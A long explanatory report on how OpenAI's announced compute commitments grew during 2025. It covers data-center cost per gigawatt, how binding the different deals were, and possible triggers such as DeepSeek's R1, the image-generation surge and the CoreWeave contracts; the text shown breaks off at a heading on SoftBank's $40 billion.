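# How OpenAI's compute commitments grew from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2025, and what triggered each step

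## What counts as a compute commitment, and how to test what triggered one

OpenAI needs large amounts of compute (chips, and the data centers and power to run them) to train AI models and serve them to users. On January 21, 2025, it announced Stargate, a joint company with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centers for OpenAI in the United States. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at "about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" in a post quoted in Bort's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (2025). A few days earlier, the investor Brad Gerstner had asked him how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could take on that much (Ma,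 2025, in Fortune).

Gerstner wanted to know how OpenAI would pay for its compute commitments, but their growth also needs an explanation. OpenAI's leaders may have seen new evidence of what AI models could do, or they may have been responding to rising revenue, rivals' building plans or a need for money.

The two figures are not fully comparable. The $500 billion was a four-year investment plan for a company with several funders, while the $1.4 trillion was Altman's count of OpenAI's own commitments over eight years. Spread evenly, the January plan comes to $125 billion a year and the November total to $175 billion, so the yearly amount rose by 40% while the total nearly tripled.

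### The gigawatt and its price

AI companies state the size of a data center in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, explained that the unit is shorthand for compute, because the electricity a site can draw limits how many chips it can run and so how much compute it can deliver. One gigawatt would supply nearly a million homes. Until recently, the largest cloud companies' sites reached only a few hundred megawatts, or less than about half a gigawatt. Power is also easier to compare over time than a count of chips, because a power connection stays the same size while Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, releases a new design every year.

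A gigawatt of data center capacity can mean either server power or total site power, which also covers cooling and other overheads. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, puts total site power at about 1.3 times what the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimated a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Applying the second figure to server power would understate the cost by roughly a third.

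OpenAI's executives used a figure of around $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in August 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang put a one-gigawatt site at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. Epoch AI's $44 billion consists of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, labor and land. The brokerage Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assigned close to one-third of spending to mechanical and electrical systems, with generators and turbines at about 6% and transformers at about 5%. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gave an earlier, lower estimate of $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips.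 The totals differ considerably, but chips and related hardware make up about two-thirds of the cost in each breakdown.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI has also modeled the total cost of ownership of such a site, meaning the cost of buying, housing, powering and running the equipment over its life, expressed per year. The model puts the total at $8.5 billion a year, of which power is about $0.6 billion. It assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and similar needs. But power is scarce, and Huang told investors that power and buildings would probably always limit growth. This is a good reason for companies to count in gigawatts even though most of the money goes on chips.

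A single price per gigawatt is hard to interpret without knowing how long the equipment lasts and whether the price is for building a site or for owning and running it. The same Epoch AI model spreads the purchase price of equipment over its working life, so each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of building 13 cents. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost of the site would rise to about $13 billion; at seven years it would fall to about $7 billion. At $8.5 billion a year, $50 billion pays for nearly six years of owning and running a gigawatt, but it is also roughly the price of building one. It is not clear which OpenAI's executives meant. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark* gives the estimate as the cost "to use" a gigawatt.

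At $50 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would buy 10 GW and $1.4 trillion would buy 28 GW. The January announcement included no gigawatt figure, but by September OpenAI and its partners were describing their target as 10 GW and $500 billion.

### Four kinds of promise

OpenAI uses the word "commitment" for promises that vary widely in how binding they are. The weakest is a stated intention, which creates no obligation to anyone. In the Stargate announcement, for example, the partners said how much the new company intended to invest, but added that they were still working to "finalize definitive agreements".

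A letter of intent goes a little further, because the parties sign a statement that they plan to reach a contract, but it usually does not bind them on the main terms. Nvidia (2025) announced one with OpenAI in September for at least 10 GW of data centers with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026).

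A buyer who has signed a purchase contract does owe something. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the supplier has not yet delivered. The commitment stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon is in this category. OpenAI signed it on November 3, 2025, for $38 billion of cloud computing over seven years, according to a list of deals compiled by the investor Tunguz.

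How firm such a contract is depends on whether the buyer can cancel it, and outsiders mostly do not know whether OpenAI can. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small newsroom that keeps a ledger of these deals, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in November 2026. It found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of that. OpenAI can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion of contracts, which are with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had to disclose more about its terms in order to sell shares to the public, and the ledger marks $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI's contracts may be just as strict, but there is not enough public information to tell.

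A lease that has begun is normally the firmest of the four. The tenant has taken over the building or equipment, owes rent whether or not it needs the space, and records the future rent as a liability on its balance sheet. A lease that has not begun can be less firm, because it may depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits, as some of Anthropic's do. OpenAI had very little committed under leases that had begun. Its lease liabilities were less than $750 million on March 31, 2026, compared with about $665 billion of purchase commitments, and it had no debt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which drew on reporting by The Information.

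That $665 billion is less than half of the $1.4 trillion Altman had named five months earlier. Unless OpenAI canceled or reduced contracts on a very large scale in between, much of the November total must have consisted of commitments weaker than signed purchases.

Adding the deals together can also count the same money twice. AIStockWire keeps leases in a separate table for this reason, since tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing. Adding a chip supplier's agreement to a cloud supplier's contract carries a similar risk, because both may concern the same building. At the time of Kress's remarks, OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through Microsoft and Oracle.

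### OpenAI at the end of 2024

OpenAI's annualized revenue run rate, its latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was roughly $6 billion in 2024, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Revenue for the whole year was lower, at $3.7 billion, as one would expect of a fast-growing company. OpenAI had costs of $12.4 billion and a net loss of $5.09 billion that year. These full-year figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a report in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At based on audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified.

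OpenAI could not pay for $500 billion of data centers at the time, since the sum was more than 80 times its revenue run rate. The Stargate partners gave SoftBank financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, which suggests that the money had to come from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, a major shareholder, for most of its computing. The January announcement called the Oracle partnership newer and promised that OpenAI would keep increasing its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *OpenAI, adding it up* (Cape Fear Advisors) estimates that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, even after signing up several new suppliers. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development and $6.05 billion was for the cost of revenue, which includes running models for customers. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*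 (Garfinkle, 2026) puts OpenAI's entire revenue that year at $13.07 billion. OpenAI therefore had a standing reason to look for other suppliers, whatever it believed about AI, and some of the 2025 deals may have served to reduce this dependence as much as to add capacity.

### Four candidate triggers

A trigger here is an event without which OpenAI would probably not have made a commitment at that time or size. There are four main candidates.

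Capability evidence means new results on what AI models can do, or on how much they improve with more compute. The clearest example in 2025 was the argument about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, told investors in August that such a model could need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single pass, and potentially more. If OpenAI learned that longer thinking produced much better answers, it had reason to want far more chips.

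A more ordinary explanation is revenue and user demand, meaning that customers wanted more than OpenAI could serve. In September, at an event at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Altman told reporters that the full building program would "not be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT", as Goldman reported. The event was staged partly to answer critics of the project.

Rivals' plans could also have influenced how quickly OpenAI made its commitments. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and both Meta and Microsoft had recently presented multi-gigawatt projects. Sites, power connections and chips are in short supply, so a company that waits may lose them to a competitor.

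Fundraising needs are the least obvious candidate, but in several of the 2025 deals, buying compute also helped OpenAI raise money. Nvidia's proposed investment would grow with each gigawatt OpenAI deployed, so a larger building plan could bring in more of Nvidia's money. Altman said at Abilene that OpenAI found it hard to pay for chips up front, because its revenue comes in over the months in which customers use them, and that the Nvidia arrangement would let it "pay as we go". When this kind of financing is available, a company may enlarge its plans even if its expectations for AI haven't changed.

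### Three tests

The same three tests apply to every step.

To have triggered a deal, an event must have come before negotiations began, not just before the announcement. Large deals take months to negotiate. The five Stargate sites that OpenAI announced on September 23, 2025 came out of a selection contest that had opened in January and drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states, and three of the five extended a July agreement with Oracle. Nothing that happened in August can have started that search, though it may have affected the size or date of the announcement. Companies seldom disclose when talks began. When that date is unknown, an event before the announcement can only be considered a possible trigger.

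One test is whether the proposed trigger is large enough to explain the step. A surge in demand that would fill one extra gigawatt does not explain a contract for ten. Revenue growth fits quite well over 2025 as a whole, since the run rate rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion while the stated total of commitments rose from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion. But this match cannot show that revenue caused any particular deal, and a company that signs for capacity years ahead is acting on the revenue it forecasts.

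*Did similar events at other times produce no step?* This test identifies explanations that were true all year. If ChatGPT was short of compute in every month of 2025, the shortage helps explain why OpenAI wanted more, but not why it signed in September rather than May. The same applies to competition, since rivals announced large projects throughout the period.

More than one trigger can pass the test for the same deal. For example, demand might explain the deal's timing, and a supplier's offer of financing might explain its size.

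### Revealed belief

Economists often infer what people expect from what they commit money to rather than from what they say, because talk costs nothing. A revealed belief is an expectation inferred in this way. If OpenAI signs for ten gigawatts, it presumably expects AI to become useful enough to pay for them. The main weakness of this inference is that a commitment shows a belief only to the extent that the buyer would lose money by being wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gigawatt costs $50 billion and will be worth $100 billion if demand for AI arrives and $10 billion if it does not. A buyer who pays in full stands to gain $50 billion or lose $40 billion, and should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 44%. A buyer who can walk away after losing $5 billion should go ahead if the chance is above 9%. An outsider who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the buyer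 was confident or had little to lose.

OpenAI in 2025 was closer to the second buyer, at least for the promises it could not have paid for with its own money. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told the Financial Times, in remarks repeated by PYMNTS, that the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments" and that many large companies now had "a lot of skin in the game on OpenAI". If demand failed to appear, much of the loss would fall on suppliers and their lenders. Nvidia orders components more than a year in advance, often under prepaid contracts that it cannot cancel, and has warned shareholders that it could be left with excess inventory if customers scale back. Advance spending by a supplier in that position is better evidence of belief than a customer's letter of intent. Kress said that, as of December 2025, Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for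 its current and next systems did not include the new agreement with OpenAI.

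## January 2025: the $500 billion Stargate pledge

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Altman, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son, and Oracle chairman Larry Ellison stood with him. OpenAI had been trying to build something similar since 2023, but the date of the announcement and the $500 billion figure had more recent causes.

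### What the partners announced

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the new company's first equity investors, and Son became its chairman. OpenAI also listed itself and Oracle as technology partners, along with three companies that were not initial funders: Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm.

The partners said that Stargate would begin deploying $100 billion of the $500 billion "immediately". According to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025), the $100 billion apparently included projects already under way, such as a data center in Abilene, Texas, so not all of it was new money.

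Abilene was the only site the partners identified. Ellison said at the event that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up there and that the number would grow to 20, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still searching more than a dozen states for another five to ten locations, O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI is combing through over a dozen U.S. states for ideal spots*. The partners had not yet chosen most of the sites, so they cannot have arrived at $500 billion by adding up the costs of particular projects.

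OpenAI stated the pledge in gigawatts only later. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), it wrote that in January 2025 it had committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and that it had already passed this mark. The 10 GW goal was public by July 2025, when it appeared in Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. OpenAI may well have had the number in mind in January, but nobody outside could have held the company to it. The change of unit also makes the pledge easier to meet, because OpenAI can secure 10 GW by renting other companies' data centers, even if the joint company never invests $500 billion.

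### The plan before 2025

The name Stargate and the figure of $100 billion both come from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. After the success of ChatGPT, the two companies spent 2023 planning increasingly large supercomputers for training AI. The biggest would hold millions of AI chips and cost about $100 billion, 100 times as much as some of the largest data centers then running. These details come from a report by The Information, quoted in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. Microsoft's staff called the project Mercury, while OpenAI's called it Stargate, after a 1994 film. The companies discussed finishing it by around 2030, although a March 2024 Reuters story carried by The Star, *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says*, gave 2028 as the launch date.

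Microsoft did not fund the $100 billion project. Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call* reproduces an account of the break from *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, by the New York Times reporters Kang and Metz. Altman was negotiating the project with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2023 when OpenAI's board suddenly fired Altman. The board took him back five days later, but the episode alarmed Nadella, who decided not to put in the money. This is hard to reconcile with the March 2024 story, in which both companies were still working on the plan, though Microsoft may have kept planning for a while without committing funds. Siegler also describes a debate inside Microsoft about whether spending on this scale made financial sense. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI had to find other backers, and the Times article traces how it did.

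Oracle and a small developer called Crusoe had been discussing the Abilene site with xAI, the competitor run by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI. Musk chose to build his own data center instead, and from June 2024 Oracle and Crusoe developed Abilene for OpenAI. xAI finished its facility in 122 days and announced it in September, with a claimed 100,000 Nvidia chips. Within weeks, OpenAI wanted to lease the whole Abilene site and fill it with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The speed of xAI's construction may help explain why OpenAI wanted the whole site, and Siegler read the move that way at the time. It cannot explain why OpenAI took the site in the first place, because OpenAI's project there had started months earlier.

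In the same month, OpenAI took a much larger proposal to the Biden administration. The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024) described a document that the company gave to officials after a White House meeting. In it, OpenAI argued for 5 GW data centers in several states, each drawing about as much power as five nuclear reactors produce. Data Center Dynamics later reported from the document that one site would cover 30 million square feet and hold about two million graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing. Two sites would total 10 GW and, at $50 billion per gigawatt, cost $500 billion. There is no evidence that OpenAI worked out the January figure this way, but it was clearly thinking on that scale four months before the announcement.

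In February 2024, Altman was in talks with the government of the United Arab Emirates and others about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand chip production. S&P Global remarked that Stargate's $500 billion looked small by comparison.

### The end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in return OpenAI had agreed to buy its computing only from Microsoft. Even the June 2024 partnership with Oracle was formally an extension of Microsoft's Azure service onto Oracle's equipment. On the day of the Stargate launch, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI build additional capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

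Microsoft gave up less than the headlines suggested. It was due to keep, until 2030, its rights to use OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also just made a new commitment to buy from Azure, which Microsoft called large without giving a figure. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* recounts that the right of first refusal ended in October 2025.

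OpenAI probably could not have set up a venture like Stargate under its old contract with Microsoft, so the change in terms was probably necessary. It is less convincing as the original cause, because OpenAI already had a partner and a building site in Texas when Microsoft loosened the terms, and Microsoft's consent looks like part of the same negotiation. The older cause was a shortage of computing capacity. The Information reported that in late 2024 Altman was not getting enough server capacity from Microsoft to stay ahead of rivals. *What to Know About 'Stargate,' OpenAI's New Venture Announced by President Trump* (Perrigo, 2025) noted that people inside OpenAI had complained about this before. The shortage explains why OpenAI wanted other suppliers, but it doesn't explain the timing, because OpenAI would have had the same reason in any month of 2024.

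### The reasoning models as evidence

The most important new evidence about AI capability in this period came from OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI released an early version of the first, o1, in September 2024, and said in December that it was testing a more advanced one, o3. It found that o1's results improved when more computation was used to train the model, and also when the model used more computation on each answer. Until then, the main way to turn more compute into better AI had been to train larger models on more data. Because o1 gave better answers with more computation, OpenAI now also had a reason to want more chips for serving its users.

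Altman's public statements grew more confident over the same months. In a January 5, 2025 blog post called "Reflections", he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI has defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people can, according to TIME. In the same post, Altman described the reasoning models as the next paradigm.

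These models are unlikely to be the origin of the project, because OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer in 2023, and work on Abilene for OpenAI began three months before the release of o1. OpenAI's leaders see research results before the public does, so early versions of this work could have influenced them in 2024. But in 2023 the planners already thought that bigger supercomputers would speed up the development of more powerful AI, and ChatGPT had just shown how popular the results could be. That belief about capability probably did drive the project, but OpenAI held it long before January 2025.

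Reasoning models could still have prompted the increase from $100 billion to $500 billion, since OpenAI presented o3 a month before the announcement. But neither the participants, in their public explanations, nor the reporters, in their accounts, made that connection. At the White House, Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", and Altman called Stargate the most important project of the era, but neither cited a new result as the reason for enlarging the plan.

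Altman also described the near future differently to different audiences. In a phone call a few days before the inauguration, he told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to Kang and Metz. On January 20, Fortune (2025) reported that he had told followers online to lower their expectations by a factor of 100, after rumors spread that OpenAI had already built AGI. He could have believed both, because a presidential term lasts four years and the rumors concerned the coming weeks. Still, a prediction Altman made while seeking Trump's support is weak evidence of what he privately expected.

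### Whether the money existed

Musk attacked the project almost at once. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited Musk to visit the first site, which was already under construction.

SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit about $15 billion at first. The partners hoped to raise the rest from existing investors and lenders. Other reports that week put the two companies' contributions at $19 billion each, with another $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX. The planned initial equity was therefore between $30 billion and $52 billion, at most about half of the $100 billion that the partners promised to deploy immediately and a tenth of the $500 billion. OpenAI, which had lost about $5 billion the year before, would have had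 to raise its share from others.

An anonymous source close to the deal told the Financial Times, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the partners "haven't figured out the structure, they haven't figured out the financing". In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, the analysts Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), who had written about OpenAI's need for capital months earlier, thought the $500 billion figure deserved some skepticism.

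Musk ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he was not neutral. His specific claim about SoftBank's cash remains unproven, and Altman denied it without giving a figure of his own. But Musk's broader point was right, because most of the $500 billion had no committed source. The construction site was real, but Oracle and Crusoe had been working on it since before the joint company existed, so it was not evidence of how much SoftBank could raise.

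Fundraising has a strong claim to be the trigger for the joint company, as distinct from the data centers. Siegler quotes Kang and Metz as reporting that OpenAI's executives were "struggling to secure the $100 billion they needed" during 2024. With Microsoft unwilling to pay, OpenAI needed a new lead investor, and Altman spent part of that year building relationships with Son and with MGX. SoftBank's willingness to take financial responsibility made it possible to announce a company with outside shareholders. (SoftBank's $40 billion investment round in OpenAI itself came later and was a separate matter.)

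In February 2026 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the joint company announced in January 2025 had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. OpenAI had instead made separate deals with individual partners. It had also broadened the meaning of "Stargate". Seetharaman and Wang reported for Reuters in 2025 that OpenAI executives were using the name for almost everything the company did with chips and data centers, including projects launched months before the White House event, so a project could count as part of Stargate even if the joint company had no role in it.

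### Why January 21

OpenAI had courted Trump since the spring of 2024 as part of an effort to win over both parties. That June, its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, met him in a Las Vegas hotel room. They showed him Sora, a then-unreleased video generator, and explained that such systems needed enormous data centers and a lot of electricity. According to a Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, they also asked for government investment and fewer local and environmental restrictions so that the United States could stay ahead of China.

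After the election, Altman had a more urgent reason to seek Trump's favor because Musk had become one of the president-elect's closest allies. Altman could not get a meeting at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. OpenAI hired lobbyists with ties to Trump, and Ellison, who had known Trump for years, vouched for Altman. A White House announcement would give OpenAI some protection from Musk and publicize its data centers.

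Kang and Metz reported that Stargate had been in the works for months and that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. Son said at the event that the partners had signed their agreement the day before. On the morning of the launch, they were still reviewing a draft of the blog post in a Washington hotel suite.

Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won," but construction in Abilene is strong evidence that the election did not trigger the whole project. Perrigo pointed out that the plans were older than the administration and involved no government money. Son was also speaking to a president who enjoyed taking credit for investments.

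A different election result might have delayed or reduced MGX's participation in Stargate. Much of the funding was to come from Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and Siegler writes that the Biden administration was worried about foreign investment on this scale. Its limits on chip exports had already frustrated Altman's attempts to raise money in the Middle East. But a Democratic administration would probably not have opposed the data centers themselves. A week before leaving office, Biden signed an order to lease federal land for gigawatt-scale AI sites, as Just Security noted.

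### Where $500 billion came from

Son gave the only direct explanation of the $500 billion figure. In December 2024 he had visited Trump in Florida and promised to invest $100 billion in the United States. Trump interrupted to ask for $200 billion, and Son laughed and called him a great negotiator, according to Bloomberg's *The ‘Science Fiction’ Behind Trump’s $1.6 Trillion Pledge Parade* (2025). At the White House in January, Son reminded Trump of that exchange and said, "Now I came back with $500". He also told Trump that the four-year schedule would fall "within your term".

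The story was partly a joke, and the two pledges may not have covered the same money. Trump told reporters that Stargate came on top of Son's earlier promise, whereas Son spoke as if the earlier promise had grown into Stargate. Still, the story fits what is known about the days before the launch. Altman called Trump shortly before the inauguration and described a completed deal worth $100 billion. Less than a week later, the public figure was $500 billion. No new site, contract or investor that could explain the difference is publicly known.

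In January 2025, the partners said they would spend $100 billion immediately, the same amount OpenAI and Microsoft had estimated for their supercomputer in 2023. The comparison is loose, because the earlier plan was for one giant facility several years away and the later one was for several sites starting immediately. But if o1 and o3 had persuaded the partners that they needed five times as much compute, their planned near-term spending would probably have risen too. Instead, the increase came entirely in a non-binding four-year goal, which the partners could raise without committing more money.

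## February to May 2025: cheap Chinese models, a demand surge and small contracts

Between February and May 2025, OpenAI faced a cheap Chinese competitor, released two major models and gained so many users that it ran short of chips. It signed cloud contracts worth up to $15.9 billion and announced one campus abroad, but it did not raise its $500 billion goal. Rising demand and better models alone may therefore not fully explain the much larger deals that came later.

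### DeepSeek's R1 and the case for buying less

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 on January 20, the day before the Stargate announcement. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). DeepSeek said R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. It also said that training V3, the model underlying R1, required less than $6 million of computing on a weaker type of Nvidia chip, NDTV reported. Investors became alarmed a week later because R1's popularity seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI requires ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. Shares in SoftBank, Stargate's main financial backer, fell by 4.7% in a day.

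If a company can train a strong model for a few million dollars and run it at a fraction of the usual cost, it needs fewer chips for the same work. R1 also made expensive models look like a worse investment. DeepSeek had caught up with o1 about four months after OpenAI released the first version. A company that spends billions to get ahead earns less from its lead if others can catch up that fast.

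The $6 million figure covered only V3's final training run. It left out the experiments leading up to that run, which also take a lot of computing, as *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) points out. But even a much higher figure would have been small next to Stargate's budget.

The main counter-argument is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 9, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". His example was the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But if each answer takes a tenth of the computing it used to, people have to ask for more than ten times as many answers before the total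 need for chips goes up. OpenAI was still short of computing capacity at the end of 2024, so growth in use and in training had probably more than canceled out the savings.

Altman first responded to R1 by saying that "more compute is more important now than ever before to succeed at our mission". He had announced a $500 billion building program a week earlier, so it would have been hard for him to say otherwise. A few days later, he conceded to Reddit users that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Fortune (2025) reported.

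Altman was more specific in March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He thought R1 had become so popular because DeepSeek gave a top model away for free and let users see its reasoning, while OpenAI hid its own models' reasoning. He said the episode had changed his mind about what to offer free users, and that they would get GPT-5. If so, R1 may have increased OpenAI's need for chips, because the company would have to run a better model for hundreds of millions of nonpaying users. Altman also expected all but the most advanced models to become commodities. He named three things that would keep their value: a giant internet business, the best research, and the ability to run models cheaply at large scale, which depends on chips, data centers and energy.

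OpenAI did not reduce its $500 billion goal after R1, but the goal was non-binding. Seven weeks after R1's release, OpenAI signed a large contract for more computing, which is better evidence of what it believed.

### GPT-4.5 and o3

OpenAI was short of chips well before that contract. In late February it released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, which Altman called "giant" and "expensive". Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the GPT-4o prices, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI says it's 'out of GPUs' as supply struggles continue*. At first, only subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan got the model. Altman said that OpenAI would install tens of thousands of chips the following week to extend access to the next tier, and that hundreds of thousands more were coming. He was "pretty sure" that users would use every one OpenAI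 could install, TechSpot reported.

OpenAI released o3 in April. The model was strong, but OpenAI's leaders learned little from the release because the company had already presented o3's results in December, before the Stargate announcement.

At an event that spring, recorded in Sequoia's *LIVE*, Altman said he had "never felt more optimistic about our research roadmap" and that OpenAI needed to build "massive amounts" of AI infrastructure. But when the interviewer asked how far his ambitions went after the latest funding round, he answered that OpenAI would try to make great models and good products, with "no master plan beyond that". Despite its high expectations of AI, OpenAI evidently did not raise its announced compute total with every new model.

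### The first CoreWeave contract

CoreWeave rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips. On March 10, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it would supply OpenAI with computing capacity under a contract worth up to $11.9 billion. As part of the deal, it would issue $350 million of its stock to OpenAI. Altman said the capacity would let OpenAI train more powerful models and serve more users, and that it complemented OpenAI's arrangements with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank.

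Those reasons would have applied in any month, and Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) explains the timing better. Microsoft declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity from CoreWeave, and OpenAI quickly took the contract instead. This also explains the size of the deal, since the two amounts are almost the same. CoreWeave disputed an earlier report that Microsoft had walked away from some of its commitments, and its chief executive called the OpenAI contract "net new". Both statements are compatible with Semafor's account, because declining an option does not break a commitment.

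OpenAI could take the contract because Microsoft had in January given up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. CoreWeave also had a strong reason to find a buyer quickly. It was about to go public, and Microsoft had provided nearly two-thirds of its 2024 revenue, according to *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025). The Decoder reported that Microsoft had stopped or delayed some of its own data center construction. Microsoft's decision to buy less therefore probably triggered OpenAI's largest contract of the spring. Semafor added that much of the money OpenAI would pay CoreWeave had originally come from Microsoft.

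### The image-generation surge

On March 25, two weeks after the CoreWeave announcement, OpenAI launched an image generator inside ChatGPT. Users flooded social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Within three days, Altman was saying the demand was "melting" OpenAI's chips, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. On March 31, a million people signed up for ChatGPT in one hour. After its launch in 2022, ChatGPT had taken five days to reach a million users, according to Morris (2025) in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*.

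The surge was clearly large, but it is doubtful that weekly users doubled lastingly. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users on March 31. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported Altman as saying that the user base had doubled in a few weeks and that about 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems. That is roughly 800 million people, which would imply about 400 million before the surge. But at the Sequoia event, Altman agreed when the interviewer put weekly users at over 500 million. His higher figure may have included occasional users.

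OpenAI dealt with the surge mainly by rationing. It limited how many images people could make, delayed the launch for free users, slowed the release of other features and borrowed computing power from its research division, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. Altman warned customers to expect delays and breakdowns. He also asked publicly, half in jest, whether anyone had "GPU capacity in 100k chunks" that OpenAI could get quickly, AiNews reported.

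About six weeks later, OpenAI bought more from CoreWeave. On its May 14 earnings call, CoreWeave mentioned a $4 billion expansion with an unnamed AI company, and a regulatory filing the next day identified the customer as OpenAI. The new agreement runs through April 2029 and the March one through October 2030, according to *CoreWeave gets additional $4B commitment from OpenAI, boosting deal to nearly $16B* (2025).

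The image surge cannot have triggered the March contract, which came first. It could have triggered the May contract, which came after it, and a few billion dollars is a reasonable response to a jump in users. Over their full terms, the two contracts come to roughly $3.4 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so this would pay for about 0.4 GW, or less after CoreWeave's profit. The Stargate goal corresponds to 10 GW.

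### SoftBank's $40 billion

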